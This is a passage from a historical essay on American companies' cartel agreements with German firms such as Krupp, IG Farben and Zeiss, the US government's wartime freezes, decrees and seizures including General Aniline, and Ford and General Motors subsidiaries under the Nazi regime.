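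Krupp had apparently insisted on common prices, but not on such high ones. In March 1929 it complained that the prices were "practically a hindrance to our import" and were damaging its reputation. It suspected General Electric of pricing German material out of the market while Carboloy was still preparing to produce. The high price therefore seems to have come from an American company building a monopoly at home, not from a German plan to weaken American industry. Krupp contributed by supplying the patents and giving up competition on price.

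In April 1936, a year after Germany announced its rearmament, Krupp and General Electric made their contract stricter. Krupp agreed to stop exporting to the United States and Canada, and General Electric agreed to stop exporting anywhere else. Carboloy now needed Krupp's consent for any new licence, and Krupp's royalty rose. Carboloy then paid two of Krupp's American dealers to leave the business, one close to $1 million and the other about $300,000.

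In October 1948 Knox found General Electric, two subsidiaries and three executives guilty on all five counts. He found that they had fixed prices, bought out competitors and divided world markets, among other offences. He made no finding on whether this had slowed war production.

Some of his findings do concern domestic capacity. Carboloy limited one licensee, Eisler Electric, to 750 pounds a year or 5% of national output, whichever was greater. It gave Ludlum Steel the rights to a new alloy only on condition that Ludlum stop making carbide. American carbide sales in 1935 totaled about 4.5 million grams, or roughly five tons. According to Reimann, a Krupp expert calculated at about that time that German industry used 22 times as much carbide per ton of steel as American industry did.

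The price's role in this gap is harder to establish. Berge quotes the second-largest American producer as saying that high prices had kept industry from learning to use the material, but that producer had its own reasons to want lower prices. Fortune thought that Britain and France had also been slow to retool, so price was probably not the only obstacle. Reimann reports that American consumption rose more than fiftyfold within two years once rearmament began. He thought that production was fairly easy to expand, but that factories could not make up 20 years of missed experience so quickly.

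General Electric also lost foreign customers because of the contract. Krupp maintained that the 1928 terms barred American exports. General Electric disagreed but gave way, except in South America, and Carboloy turned down a substantial Russian order. Knox did not describe any refusal of a British or French order.

Reimann writes that Carboloy sent Krupp's representative in Switzerland reports on how much carbide was produced or sold, and that these helped Germany judge America's capacity to make arms. No court ruled on that claim, but Krupp could have estimated American sales from its royalties alone. At the 1928 rate, Krupp earned $3.33 a pound before legal costs, so about $33,000 in royalties would have implied sales of 9,900 pounds, roughly the national total for 1935.

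General Electric's main defence was that the wording of the indictment obliged the government to prove that the company knew it was pooling independent, competing patents. Knox ruled that the government did not have to prove this. The company's lawyers also argued that it had bought a lawful monopoly, that the German patents were basic to the industry, and that it was harsh to convict a company for relying on rights the Patent Office had granted. Knox answered that a patent does not permit a conspiracy to abuse it. It is also doubtful that General Electric needed the German technology. By 1927 its engineers had applied for patents on their own methods, which were quicker than the German one. In December 1935, according to Reimann, an executive of British Thomson-Houston told General Electric's international subsidiary that the Krupp patent was "thoroughly bad" but that he did not want a court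 to declare it invalid. In July 1940 the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan declared it invalid in *General Electric Co. v. Willey's Carbide Tool Co.* and also struck down two of General Electric's own patents. General Electric had been suing competitors since 1930, but it had settled, dropped or delayed every earlier case before a judge could examine the patents.

### Alcoa, Dow and IG Farben

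Magnesium is about a third lighter than aluminium, which makes its alloys useful in aircraft. At least eight American firms produced it at the end of the First World War, but by 1920 only Dow Chemical and a subsidiary of Alcoa, the dominant American aluminium company, remained. The price fell from $5 a pound to 55 cents by 1927. Alcoa's subsidiary then stopped making magnesium and bought it from Dow.

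Reimann, who used the Justice Department's charges and company letters, gives the fullest account of what followed. In 1931 Alcoa and IG Farben pooled their magnesium patents in the Magnesium Development Corporation, which never made any metal. Only Dow received a licence, which limited its plant to 6,000 tons a year. Dow also agreed not to export to Europe, except to Germany and up to 150 tons to one British customer. The Justice Department charged that Alcoa, its subsidiary and Dow had also agreed to keep magnesium one-third more expensive than aluminium.

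Germany moved far ahead in production, although estimates differ widely. The US Bureau of Mines put German output at 12,080 tons in 1937 and 19,000 tons in 1940. A Nazi economic writer claimed 21,000 tons for 1937, and Reimann elsewhere gives 60,000 to 75,000 tons for 1940. The bureau's figures for each country's share of world output imply that the United States made about 2,000 tons in 1937 and 5,000 in 1940.

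If those estimates are right, the 6,000-ton limit cannot explain America's low output in 1937, because Dow was making only a third of that amount. By 1940 Dow's output was close enough to the limit for it to matter, just as the aircraft industry was expanding. The refusal to license anyone else may have done more harm, since it prevented competitors from developing new uses and cutting the price.

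The alleged price rule is weaker evidence than it first appears. Magnesium is much lighter than aluminium, so the metal for a part of the same size would have cost slightly less even at a price one-third higher per pound. Reimann's belief that Alcoa wanted to protect its investment in aluminium is plausible, but it is an inference. Germany also had its own reason to prefer magnesium, because it could make the metal from by-products of its potash industry, while its aluminium industry had long depended on imported bauxite.

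The export terms would have kept American magnesium from Britain and France, but Reimann does not identify an order that Dow refused because of them. He writes that Germany bought a large part of Dow's output. If so, the agreement let Dow supply a rearming Germany but allowed it almost no sales to Germany's likely opponents.

In this case, an employee leaked the information. The Magnesium Development Corporation hired Heinz Menking, a German citizen and Nazi party member, at Farben's suggestion. On March 15, 1935, the day before Germany announced conscription, he sent Germany a report listing the magnesium parts in American aircraft engines. An executive of Alcoa's subsidiary had it marked "extremely confidential", noting that American firms did not normally publicise such information without the manufacturer's written approval. In October 1936 the corporation's president wrote that he was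 reluctant to ask the War Department to let Menking visit aircraft factories, because the request would reveal Menking's nationality and employer. The letters suggest that the Americans knew Menking's position would cause trouble, but not that they thought he was a spy.

The case ended in a consent decree on April 15, 1942, the day the government filed its complaint. The decree, issued by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York in *U. S. vs. Aluminum Co., of America, et al*, cancelled the patent agreements that Alcoa and its affiliates had made with Dow since 1927. It required the companies to license their existing patents to anyone who asked. Patents on working the metal would be free permanently to firms that shared their own on the same terms. Patents on producing it would be free on that condition until six months after the fighting ended, and available for a reasonable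 royalty afterwards. Although the United States was at war with Germany, the decree did not forbid new agreements with IG Farben and required only that the companies send the Justice Department a copy within ten days.

The companies asserted their innocence, and the court heard no testimony and made no findings. The decree therefore confirms that patent agreements existed, but the output limit, the export terms and the price rule remain allegations.

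### Bausch and Lomb and Zeiss

Time reported in 1940 that Bausch and Lomb of Rochester, New York, made about half the military optical goods sold in the United States. Much of its technology came from Carl Zeiss of Jena. According to Berge, Zeiss had bought a fifth of the American company in 1907, but cut off its supply of optical glass in 1915 because Bausch and Lomb was selling instruments to Germany's enemies. The Bausch and Lomb families bought back the shares.

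The companies made a new 20-year agreement in April 1921. Zeiss supplied designs and know-how, and Bausch and Lomb paid a royalty, initially 7%, on all its military sales except field glasses. Bausch and Lomb would not sell military instruments outside the United States, and Zeiss would not sell them inside, unless the two agreed on terms. Both promised to keep the agreement secret. Because the Versailles Treaty restricted German arms production, Zeiss made its instruments through a subsidiary called Nedinsco, just across the Dutch border.

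Under a 1925 supplement, if a government sought a quote from the partner not assigned to its market, that partner would bid a price set by the other, up to 20% above normal. In 1926 Bausch and Lomb's lawyers advised that the agreement was illegal, so the companies removed the division of markets from the text but continued to observe it. In January 1927 Edward Bausch, later Bausch and Lomb's chairman, wrote that the company was "not to bid on any military instruments" for use abroad.

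The letters Berge prints are strong evidence that the company refused foreign customers because of the agreement. In 1926 Bausch and Lomb turned down an order for the Mexican War Department and told a colleague that "the real reason" was Zeiss. In March 1938 it told the British military attaché that it could not take British orders, without saying why. Three months later a New York firm asked for help equipping an English factory to make lenses. Bausch and Lomb replied that its lawyers considered the company "absolutely tied up" by its contracts.

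The company gave the public a different explanation. In 1936 Edward Bausch said it had refused millions of dollars of foreign orders, including more than $1.5 million from Britain and France, because the instruments might one day be used against the United States. He said the company had developed this policy in close understanding with the Army and Navy. He may have believed in the policy, and the services may have welcomed it, but the contract already required the company to send such orders to Zeiss. The public had no way of knowing that this apparently voluntary security policy was also a commercial obligation to a German firm.

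Damage to American capacity is harder to prove. Fortune ranked optical instruments fourth among defence bottlenecks in October 1940, and Berge blamed the agreement for a substantial part of the problem. He cited a 1932 letter in which Bausch and Lomb planned to frighten a competitor, Keuffel & Esser, away from an Army order by claiming patent infringement a few days before the bids opened. But Keuffel & Esser was still winning such orders in 1934. Bausch and Lomb's refusal of British and French orders may have mattered more, because they could have paid for machines and skilled workers while the US government was buying little.

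Bausch and Lomb told Zeiss in February 1939 that during the first years of the agreement the American government had been "very little interested" in instruments for aiming guns and had spent very little on them. It also argued that Zeiss had been well compensated, because the agreement had kept Zeiss's scientists together when the company could not make war materials. Zeiss denied this and replied that the royalties were too small to support even a small part of the work. Each company was trying to show that the other had gained more, so neither letter settles the matter. But if Bausch and Lomb was right, the agreement both limited American exports and helped preserve German capacity.

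The company's claim that it needed German technology is convincing for the early years. In 1921 the US Navy wanted range-finders and periscopes quickly, and asked for a copy of the agreement as a guarantee of Zeiss quality. Bausch and Lomb later said it had shown the contract to the American naval observer in Berlin. Berge answers that it showed him only part of the contract, but the Navy clearly knew about the connection and wanted the benefits.

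Those benefits shrank after Hitler came to power. Carl Bausch, a vice-president, visited the Dutch plant in 1934 but could see none of the design work at Jena. In April 1938 he wrote that the company had paid $139,000 over five years for no benefit, except that the contract might have kept Zeiss out of the American market.

Meanwhile, Bausch and Lomb continued to send information to Germany through its representative in Frankfurt. Because the royalty was a percentage of sales, Zeiss expected regular lists of the instruments delivered and their prices. A report for the spring of 1929 gave numbers of anti-aircraft range-finders, periscopes and bombsights. In April 1933, soon after Hitler took office, Nedinsco also asked which instruments the American forces were using and testing. That December Bausch and Lomb admitted that its reports violated the secrecy clauses in its government contracts,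 but it sent the latest one anyway and asked Zeiss to keep it "under lock and key".

The regular lists apparently stopped after 1934, but Bausch and Lomb kept sending Zeiss other information. In October 1936 it sent the dimensions of a new Navy submarine periscope to get help with the design. In 1939, after Germany had occupied Prague, it disclosed its recent sales under Zeiss patents and about $1 million of orders. The 1921 agreement had excused either company from sharing military designs if its own government demanded secrecy. By January 1939 Zeiss was citing Germany's national interests as its reason for restricting visits to its plant, but Bausch and Lomb had kept reporting to Zeiss despite its own government's secrecy rules.

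The letters prove that Zeiss received confidential information, but not that the German forces used it. The Frankfurt representative reported that Zeiss kept the papers locked away and let only a few people see them. Reimann claims that data from an unnamed American plant helped the German General Staff follow the growth of the US Navy and air corps. Zeiss supplied the German military, so it could easily have passed the reports on, but none of the letters describes it doing so.

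A federal grand jury indicted Bausch and Lomb in the spring of 1940. Its president, M. H. Eisenhart, pointed to the Navy's satisfaction with its work and said he could see "no constructive motive" for the case. Time reported that the company then pleaded nolo contendere, meaning it did not contest the charge. On July 9 it accepted the decree of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York in *United States v. Bausch & Lomb Optical Company, et al* (1940). The decree declared the 1921 agreement and its later versions unlawful, stopped the royalties until further order, and barred the company from dividing markets or bidding at another manufacturer's request. The decree contained no findings of fact, and the company maintained its innocence.

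### The Remington licence

An ammunition licence reportedly barred Remington Arms, which DuPont had controlled since 1933, from selling to the British Empire. Prosecutors before the Nuernberg Military Tribunal charged that an agreement between a DuPont subsidiary and a Farben subsidiary had prevented a sale of primed ammunition in the United States in early 1941. Reimann similarly describes a large American arms plant that considered itself "honour bound" not to sell certain products to the British Empire. Neither account is a court finding.

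Remington may have had another reason to stay out of that market. In a separate complaint of January 1944, which Berge summarises, the Justice Department charged that Remington had joined DuPont's market-sharing with Imperial Chemical Industries, DuPont's British partner. Remington could therefore have owed similar promises to a German partner and a British one. The Nuremberg charge concerns a lost sale and does not allege that the licence reduced American capacity or that royalty reports went to Germany under it.

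### How the agreements ended

None of the three main agreements ended because the American partner objected to German rearmament.

| Agreement | Began | Ended | Time after March 1935 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bausch and Lomb and Zeiss | 1921 | July 1940 | 5 years 4 months |
| General Electric and Krupp | 1928 | December 1941 | 6 years 9 months |
| Alcoa, Dow and IG Farben | 1931 | April 1942 | 7 years 1 month |

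Bausch and Lomb came closest to leaving its agreement by choice. Eisenhart told Time that in the summer of 1938 the company told Zeiss it wanted to break the contract because it was no longer getting value for its money. It later stopped paying royalties on unpatented products, but Zeiss never accepted that any part of the agreement was over. According to the 1940 decree, the companies had already suspended the agreement because they could no longer carry it out. The agreement therefore probably stopped operating some months before the date in the table.

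General Electric and Krupp were still negotiating after war began in Europe. In December 1939 General Electric's representative in Germany reported that Krupp wanted a lump sum in place of future royalties and might extend the contract to 1952. Krupp also wanted its name kept out of telegrams "that might reach improper hands". The Michigan ruling of 1940 removed most of the contract's legal basis, and a grand jury indicted the company in October 1941. Even so, Reimann writes that Carboloy was still trying to pay Krupp during the second year of the war, and that the two broke off relations only after Pearl Harbor.

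## Sterling Products, General Aniline and the wartime seizure of German assets

American companies seldom ended their German agreements without government pressure. Between 1940 and 1942, the government's tools ranged from freezing assets to seizing them. These worked quickly on Sterling Products, a drug company that went from IG Farben's partner to its competitor within about a year. General Aniline and Film, a maker of dyes and photographic film that Farben secretly owned, was much harder to deal with. The government took control of it in 1942 and was still negotiating with its former owners in 1963.

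### The government's tools

The mildest measure was an asset freeze, under which owners kept their property but could not sell or move it without the Treasury's permission. The Treasury froze Dutch assets in the United States when Germany invaded the Netherlands in May 1940, and in June 1941 President Roosevelt extended the freeze to the rest of continental Europe. The order covered about $1.5 billion of Swiss-owned assets, according to Borkin's *The Crime and Punishment of I.G. Farben* (1979), and officials suspected that some of these really belonged to Germans. Borkin had run the Justice Department's patent and cartel section, so he knew the cases well but was hardly neutral.

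A consent decree could cancel contracts, stop royalties or even force a sale. In *United States of America v. Swiss Bank Corporation* (1941), the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey made the bank give up its stock in a hormone manufacturer. Decrees bound a company but left old friendships in place. Officials could address this by pressing the company to replace the executives who had made its German agreements.

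Vesting transferred ownership to the Alien Property Custodian, who could vote the shares, dismiss the directors and sell the business. Congress had created this power in the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, and by early 1919 the Custodian held property worth more than $500 million. But the law covered only enemies and their allies, so it did not reach an American company that a German firm owned through a neutral country. On December 18, 1941, Congress closed this gap by letting the president take the property of any foreigner.

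Compulsory licensing allowed American firms to use a patent without its owner's consent. It was in one respect the most severe measure, because the government could return seized shares but could not take back what competitors had learned from using an invention.

### Sterling Products

Sterling owed its aspirin business to an earlier seizure. At the end of the First World War, the Custodian sold Sterling the American subsidiary of Bayer, the German company that had invented aspirin, for $5.3 million. The purchase included patents and machinery, but *Compulsory Licensing* (Moser and Voena, 2012) recounts that Sterling's subsidiary Winthrop could not work out how to make the 63 drugs it was supposed to sell. The authorities had jailed or deported the German supervisors, and Bayer had written its patents obscurely.

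Sterling therefore went back to Bayer, signing a contract that covered Latin America in 1920. In 1923 it gave Bayer half of Winthrop in exchange for manufacturing methods and future patents. Bayer became part of IG Farben two years later. The government had broken a German tie by force, and within five years the American buyer had rebuilt it for commercial reasons.

During the Second World War this partnership helped Farben get around the British naval blockade. Martin, drawing on newspaper reports, writes that Sterling shipped American drugs in bulk to Farben's agencies in Latin America, which labelled them "made in Germany". *Sterling Drug, Inc*, a company history, adds that in 1941 Farben asked for Winthrop's prescription drugs, although the contract provided only for emergency supplies of aspirin. Sterling's chairman, William Weiss, ordered the shipment after two and a half days of debate,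 and Britain blacklisted Sterling for it.

The Justice Department filed two complaints on September 5, 1941, and Sterling accepted decrees in both cases the same day without admitting anything. In *U. S. v. Alba Pharmaceutical Company, Inc*, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York declared Sterling's agreements with Farben unlawful. Sterling had to end its joint distribution in Latin America by December 31, give up its licences to Farben's trademarks and stop paying royalties. The decree also barred Sterling from agreeing with any other drug manufacturer to stay out of a foreign market.

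A committee from the State, Justice and Treasury departments also demanded new management. Weiss, his co-founder Albert Diebold and 48 other employees left. Their successors won government support for a sales campaign against Farben in Latin America that used 1,000 salesmen and 27 million free samples. After a year, Sterling's subsidiary there was selling more aspirin than Farben had sold in either 1940 or 1941. Time later reported that Sterling's Latin American sales had reached $10 million a year and produced almost 10% of its profit. At the Custodian's request, Sterling was also trying to buy about 120 of Farben's trademarks in the region to keep them off the market.

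The decree worked partly because it reversed Sterling's incentives. Under the contract, Sterling earned money by cooperating with Farben. After the decree, it could profit from every customer Farben lost. The new managers also had no old partnership to protect. But conditions were unusually favourable for Sterling, because the blockade made it hard for Farben to supply its customers. A company whose foreign partner could still compete freely might have gained much less from the break.

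The separation lasted. Sterling bought the German half of Winthrop for $9.5 million in 1945, after the government seized it. The re-established German Bayer later sued Sterling over its 1941 breach of the cartel agreement, as Chief Judge Biggs recorded. The Custodian did not always sell seized property to outsiders, however. In 1953 he sold Farben's half of Jasco, the joint company at the centre of the rubber dispute, to a subsidiary of Standard Oil for $1.2 million.

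### How IG Farben hid General Aniline

General Aniline owned dye factories and Agfa Ansco, the second-largest American photographic company after Eastman Kodak. Hermann Schmitz, Farben's finance chief, designed the scheme that concealed who owned General Aniline. He had seen a similar scheme succeed with shares in the American Metal Company that belonged to his former employer, Metallgesellschaft of Frankfurt. The Custodian seized those shares during the First World War, and the German owners later claimed that a Swiss company had bought them by spoken agreement before America entered the war.

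The claim was false, but in 1921 the Custodian, Thomas Miller, approved it within three days and paid out almost $7 million. The owners had paid a politically connected fixer, who shared the money with officials. Miller eventually received an 18-month prison sentence. The government won a $15 million judgment against the Swiss company in 1938, but by then it could find only about $60,000 of the company's assets.

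Schmitz began to build Farben's own version in 1929 by setting up a holding company in Switzerland, I.G. Chemie, at first mainly to avoid German taxes and raise capital. Swiss investors bought its shares because Farben guaranteed them the same dividend it paid its own shareholders. In return, Farben received an option to buy I.G. Chemie's assets whenever it chose, so it could control the company without appearing as its owner.

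He then created the American I.G. Chemical Company, as General Aniline was first called. It raised $30 million by selling bonds to Americans, who could exchange them only for non-voting shares. Farben placed the voting shares with a Swiss banker, Eduard Greutert, who distributed them among Swiss and Dutch companies and a few individuals. In 1933 some of these voting shares passed to Mithras, a Zurich company that consisted of one lawyer and his secretary in a tiny office. The American company's board included Walter Teagle of Standard Oil and Edsel Ford of the Ford Motor Company, whose names reassured investors.

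From 1934 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, asked the company whether it had a corporate parent. It answered "None", and in 1937 it denied that Farben controlled it. At a hearing in 1938 its president, who was Schmitz's brother, said he did not know who owned it. Teagle, a director since its foundation, said the same. Farben wrote that it had no direct or indirect interest in the company, while Greutert's bank refused to answer, citing Swiss secrecy law. The commission suspected these answers were untrue but could not identify the owners. A test that looks for shareholdings above 50%, like the one the AI company Anthropic now applies to its customers, would also have failed here unless someone could find out whom the registered shareholders were holding the shares for.

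The Treasury's freeze order of May 1940 upset the arrangement because it also covered General Aniline, whose largest registered shareholders were Dutch. Farben now wanted to present I.G. Chemie as the true owner and as an independent Swiss company. The option connected the two companies on paper, so Farben asked the German Economics Ministry for permission to cancel it. A Farben official assured the ministry that the ties "would not be completely severed but would continue to exist in other forms".

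I.G. Chemie's shareholders approved the change in June. Schmitz resigned as president, although his brother-in-law stayed on the board. General Aniline then told the commission that I.G. Chemie held 91% of its controlling stock and had no parent company.

The promise to the ministry is strong but not conclusive evidence of a sham. Farben needed the ministry's approval, so it had a motive to exaggerate its remaining influence, just as it may have misled Berlin about rubber. A later warning from the German central bank and Foreign Office is harder to discount. After the Americans seized General Aniline, the two bodies opposed retaliating against American property in Germany because this would be "a frank admission of what we have been so far trying to conceal". They were writing to other German officials and had no obvious reason to invent a German interest.

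### Freeze, seizure and settlement

The freeze changed General Aniline before the government took any of its shares. The company's American directors needed Treasury approval for its financial transactions, the public regarded it as a Nazi front, and some of the directors feared prosecution. Led by Hugh Williamson, they tried to find an American buyer. The head of International Telephone & Telegraph was interested. He evidently thought that Germans owned General Aniline, because he proposed to the German government that they exchange it for one of his company's German factories.

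I.G. Chemie instead offered the shares to Ernest Halbach, who ran Farben's American dye-sales business. Williamson objected that Halbach was "our own hired man", and the Treasury refused the sale in October 1941. By then the directors had dismissed Schmitz's brother as president. They ignored a cable from Basel demanding their resignations and appointed one friend of Roosevelt as president and another as a director. The freeze had given the managers a personal reason to turn against the owners. Their independence might not have lasted, because I.G. Chemie still held the votes and could have removed them once the freeze ended.

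Vesting removed that danger. On April 24, 1942, the Custodian, Leo Crowley, took control of the company by seizing the shares and replacing every director. The dispute over its ownership continued for another 22 years.

After the war I.G. Chemie renamed itself Interhandel. A Swiss government office examined its files and concluded that it was genuinely Swiss. American officials, who had captured thousands of Farben's documents, did not believe this. In 1948 Interhandel sued for the return of its shares. It did not deny that Farben had controlled it before June 1940, but argued that the changes made that month had ended Farben's control. A court dismissed the suit in 1953 because Interhandel would not produce its Swiss banker's records, and the Supreme Court revived it in 1958. No American court decided whether the 1940 changes had actually ended Farben's control.

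Attorney General Robert Kennedy announced a settlement in March 1963. The government would sell General Aniline and keep the first 11% of the proceeds, to cover shares that Interhandel did not claim. The two sides would divide the rest equally, and Interhandel would bear $24 million of taxes and other claims. If General Aniline sold for $300 million, Interhandel would receive about $110 million. In 1950 Interhandel had offered to settle for $14 million. A court approved the agreement in April 1964.

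### What licensing German patents achieved

The patents the government seized in the First World War are a better test of compulsory licensing because researchers can follow the results for two decades. The Custodian sold about 5,000 German patents to the Chemical Foundation, which licensed them to American firms. The Foundation paid $250,000, or about $50 per patent, according to Time. The government later sued to undo the sale, arguing that the price was too low, and lost.

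Moser and Voena studied 727 licensed chemical patents. The US patent office sorts inventions into narrow subclasses, and the 19 broad classes in the study contained 7,248 of them. In 336 subclasses American firms had received at least one licence, and the other 6,912 served as the comparison group. Both groups benefited from new tariffs and better scientific training, but only one had licences. For each year from 1875 to 1939, Moser and Voena counted the American patents granted to domestic inventors in each subclass. Their basic method, called difference-in-differences, estimates

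effect = (change in licensed subclasses after 1918) − (change in other subclasses after 1918)

Moser and Voena also adjusted for lasting differences between subclasses, for events that affected every subclass in a given year, and for patenting by foreigners. Licensed subclasses gained 0.151 extra domestic patents a year, about 24% of the post-war average of 0.619. Across several versions of the calculation, they put the increase at about 20%.

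Firms chose which patents to license, and may have chosen fields that were about to grow anyway. Several checks count against this explanation. The two groups had followed similar trends before the war. French inventors, who could not obtain the licences, did not patent more in the licensed subclasses. Moser and Voena also predicted licensing from the number of enemy patents available in each field, to reduce the influence of the firms' choices, and got a somewhat larger estimate.

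The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The patent office lists many inventions in several subclasses, so one patent can count more than once. When Moser and Voena counted only each patent's main subclass, the increase fell to 8% and was no longer statistically significant.

The benefits also came slowly. The Chemical Foundation had issued most of the licences by 1922, but the benefits first became statistically significant in 1927 and were strongest after 1931. DuPont's first batches of indigo, for example, came out green instead of blue. Licences granted in 1942, including those under the rubber decree, were therefore unlikely to create much new expertise before the war ended, except in firms whose engineers already understood the process.

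Licensing also did not drive German inventors away. They received 259 American patents in the studied fields in 1911, 32 in 1919 and 353 in 1930. In a later study of German patents, Baten, Bianchi and Moser found that American licensing was associated with a 28% increase in invention in Germany, perhaps because the new competition pushed German firms to invent more. The policy seems to have strengthened American chemistry without lasting harm to Germany's.

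### Why the armed services had cases postponed

By 1942 the government was prosecuting some of the companies it needed for war supplies. The armed services complained that antitrust cases took executives and engineers away from production. Under an arrangement Roosevelt approved in March 1942, the Secretary of War or the Secretary of the Navy could ask the Attorney General to postpone a case that would interfere with the war effort, and the president would settle any disagreement.

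The government had already made a smaller concession. In an April 1941 letter, Attorney General Robert Jackson promised not to prosecute companies for joint action that a defence agency had requested and its lawyers had approved. The Sterling decree includes the letter as an exhibit. Companies working together on government orders needed such protection. The 1942 deferral went further, because it could delay punishment for private agreements that no official had requested.

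The delays could be long. General Electric was convicted over tungsten carbide seven years after its indictment, and at 10% interest a delay of that length roughly halves the present cost of a fine. A government that depends on a firm's output therefore has trouble threatening it credibly, at least while the emergency lasts.

Companies could still be convicted despite the deferral, as General Electric was, and cases that the parties could settle quickly still went ahead. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York entered the magnesium decree in April 1942, nine days before the Custodian seized General Aniline. Seizure suited wartime needs because it took property from a foreign owner while the factory kept running. The government could therefore treat Farben harshly while being lenient with its American partners.

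### Late, mild or political?

Critics thought the government acted too late. Sterling was still helping Farben to supply Latin America in 1941, well into the European war, and the Securities and Exchange Commission had doubted what General Aniline told it since 1937. In the government's defence, the United States was neutral until December 1941 and had no power before then to seize a Swiss company's property. This excuses the late seizure better than the slow investigation, because companies already had a legal duty to answer the commission truthfully, and General Aniline gave false answers for years.

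The complaint that the decrees were too mild is also partly justified. Time wrote that the Sterling announcement "tasted like milk toast", though it called the decree a victory for the government. The decree ended the search of Sterling's files, as Martin complained, but it also gave the Justice Department access to the company's records and staff to check compliance. A trial would have revealed more about the partnership but might have taken years to end it, while the decree did so in four months.

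Political influence is harder to assess. Martin repeats a newspaper columnist's hint that Thomas Corcoran, a former Roosevelt adviser who represented Sterling, persuaded Attorney General Francis Biddle to drop a prosecution. Corcoran's brother was a Sterling executive, and the company history credits both men with winning government support for the Latin American campaign. The brothers clearly had access to officials, but neither account proves that it softened the decree.

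The General Aniline settlement raises similar doubts. Interhandel's chief negotiator, Alfred Schaefer, made little progress in Washington until he engaged Prince Radziwill, President Kennedy's brother-in-law. Robert Kennedy then agreed to meet Schaefer "as a courtesy to the intermediary" and accepted an equal split in principle, although his staff unanimously opposed any settlement. They believed they would win the case with the captured documents.

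Kennedy answered that selling the company without a settlement would mean up to three more years in court, and his deputy expected Interhandel to take the dispute to the International Court of Justice if it lost. An earlier attorney general, Tom Clark, had also been willing to pay, and offered $12 million in 1950. After Kennedy met Schaefer, the Justice Department made the terms harsher for Interhandel by charging it the whole $24 million of taxes and claims. Radziwill got a meeting that Interhandel's other representatives had failed to get, but Borkin does not show that Radziwill changed the price.

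## Ford, General Motors and IBM subsidiaries in Nazi Germany

American companies also owned property in Germany that the German government could treat much as the US government treated General Aniline. When war began in Europe, 250 American firms had more than $450 million of assets in Germany, according to Ford Motor Company's *Research Findings About Ford-Werke Under the Nazi Regime* (2001). Ford's archivists compiled this history after a BBC inquiry and a lawsuit about forced labour.

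General Motors had the second-largest American investment in Germany. It acquired Adam Opel, the country's biggest carmaker, between 1929 and 1931. Opel accounted for 12.18% of total American investment there, or about $55 million, and in 1938 it sold 136,450 cars, almost 40% of the German market. Ford's subsidiary, Ford-Werke, opened a factory in Cologne in 1931. It was the 16th-largest American investment, with 1.9% of the total, or about $8.5 million, and had just under 11% of the car market.

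IBM's subsidiary Dehomag supplied machines that the German state used to sort and count punched cards for its censuses. Dehomag began as an independent German licensee of American patents, and IBM's predecessor took control of it in the early 1920s, although *American Corporations and Hitler* calls IBM its founder.

The American owners had tried to make their subsidiaries look local even before Hitler took power. General Motors' president promised in a speech that Opel would remain "at all times a German institution" (German History in Documents and Images, *General Motors President on the Acquisition of Adam Opel AG*, 1929). This was an ordinary reassurance in 1929, but after 1933 a German institution had to serve the aims of the Nazi government.

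### How blocked profits raised the cost of leaving

The historian Henry Turner wrote *General Motors and the Nazis* after directing a review of General Motors' archives that the company paid for. Understanding Society's blog essay *Multinational corporate accountability and control during the Nazi period* (2021) summarises his account of Opel, General Motors' German subsidiary. General Motors could not take its profits out of Germany or sell Opel to a German buyer at a fair price, and the regime could force Opel to follow its policies. Tesla's factory in Shanghai and Microsoft's staff in China are broadly similar ties, though under far milder conditions.

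Germany had restricted payments abroad since before Hitler took power. Ford-Werke owed a Ford holding company in Luxembourg RM 810,000 in dividends for 1930 but had paid only about half by late 1931. It next declared a dividend in 1938. The government prohibited payment outside Germany, so that dividend and every later one through 1943 went into a blocked account.

Profits that cannot leave have few uses except local expansion, and a bigger plant gives its owner more to lose. Let V be the value of the plant and s the fraction of it that a forced sale would bring. Let q be the chance that an owner who waits will eventually recover the whole plant, and C the cost at home of staying, such as boycotts or lost government orders. Self-interest favours staying when

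(q − s) × V > C

Opel's $55 million can serve as the starting value, although it comes from a list compiled in 1943 and so probably includes years of reinvested profit. The other numbers here are invented. If a forced sale would bring 20% of the plant's value and the chance of full recovery is 50%, waiting is worth $16.5 million more than selling. If the plant earns 10% a year and reinvests all of it, after five years the plant is worth about $89 million and the advantage of waiting grows to about $27 million. A cost at home of $20 million would therefore have persuaded the owner to leave at the start but not five years later, even though the owner had received no money in between. The effect reverses if the owner thinks the chance of recovery is below 20%, because the advantage of selling then grows with the plant.

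German officials understood that this hope was useful to them. At a meeting in February 1940, they decided to protect most foreign-owned companies and keep them producing, because the companies could contribute to the war economy. They also noted that Germany could ransom the companies back to their owners after the war.

Ford-Werke's accounts only partly fit the mechanism. Its total assets grew 69% between 1933 and 1938, to RM 43.5 million, but its net income in 1938 was only RM 0.9 million. Profits that small could not have paid for most of the growth, so borrowing or new capital must have covered much of it. Ford's wish to keep a struggling factory open therefore tied it to Germany more than trapped earnings did.

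### What Ford's executives approved

Ford-Werke began the Nazi period on bad terms with the government. Ford wanted parts interchangeable with those of its other factories, while officials wanted German standards and materials. In 1934 Ford's executives refused to build a plant in Hamburg, which officials considered less exposed to foreign powers than Cologne. In 1936 they rejected a merger with a German firm, Stoewer, that Hitler's economic adviser supported. The government responded by withholding orders rather than confiscating the factory. Heinrich Albert, the German lawyer who later chaired Ford-Werke's board, wrote after the second refusal that the company seemed unlikely ever to get government business.

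The executives also resisted when party officials pressed Albert to replace Erich Diestel, Ford-Werke's manager from 1935, who had Jewish ancestry. Charles Sorensen, who ran Ford's production worldwide, objected in 1936 that business was prospering and that Albert was "altogether too impressed" with the need to cooperate with the authorities. Diestel kept his job until late 1938, when Sorensen, Edsel Ford and others agreed to remove him. By then he had quarrelled with Albert and broken company rules, so his ancestry may not have been the deciding reason.

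Ford gave way sooner on trade. Under a 1936 agreement, Ford-Werke exported vehicles and parts in return for permission to import rubber from other Ford companies, and the government took 30% of the tyres that German manufacturers made from this rubber. A wider deal brought 1.9 million pounds of rubber and 130,000 pounds of copper into Germany in early 1937. From that year the agreements reserved part of the materials for other German firms, so Ford was supplying scarce imports to a rearming state to keep its own subsidiary working.

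In the spring of 1937 the War Ministry asked whether Ford-Werke could build a special army truck near Berlin. Albert took the proposal to Ford's head office in Dearborn, Michigan, that November. In December he assured an American executive that the vehicles were not war material, and in January 1938 Sorensen approved the project "in principle". Albert then cabled a colleague who was travelling to Dearborn, advising against any explanation of the product because it would only lead the Americans to restrict their approval. A few weeks later the army told Albert that it wanted a troop carrier and that no technical details could be sent to the United States.

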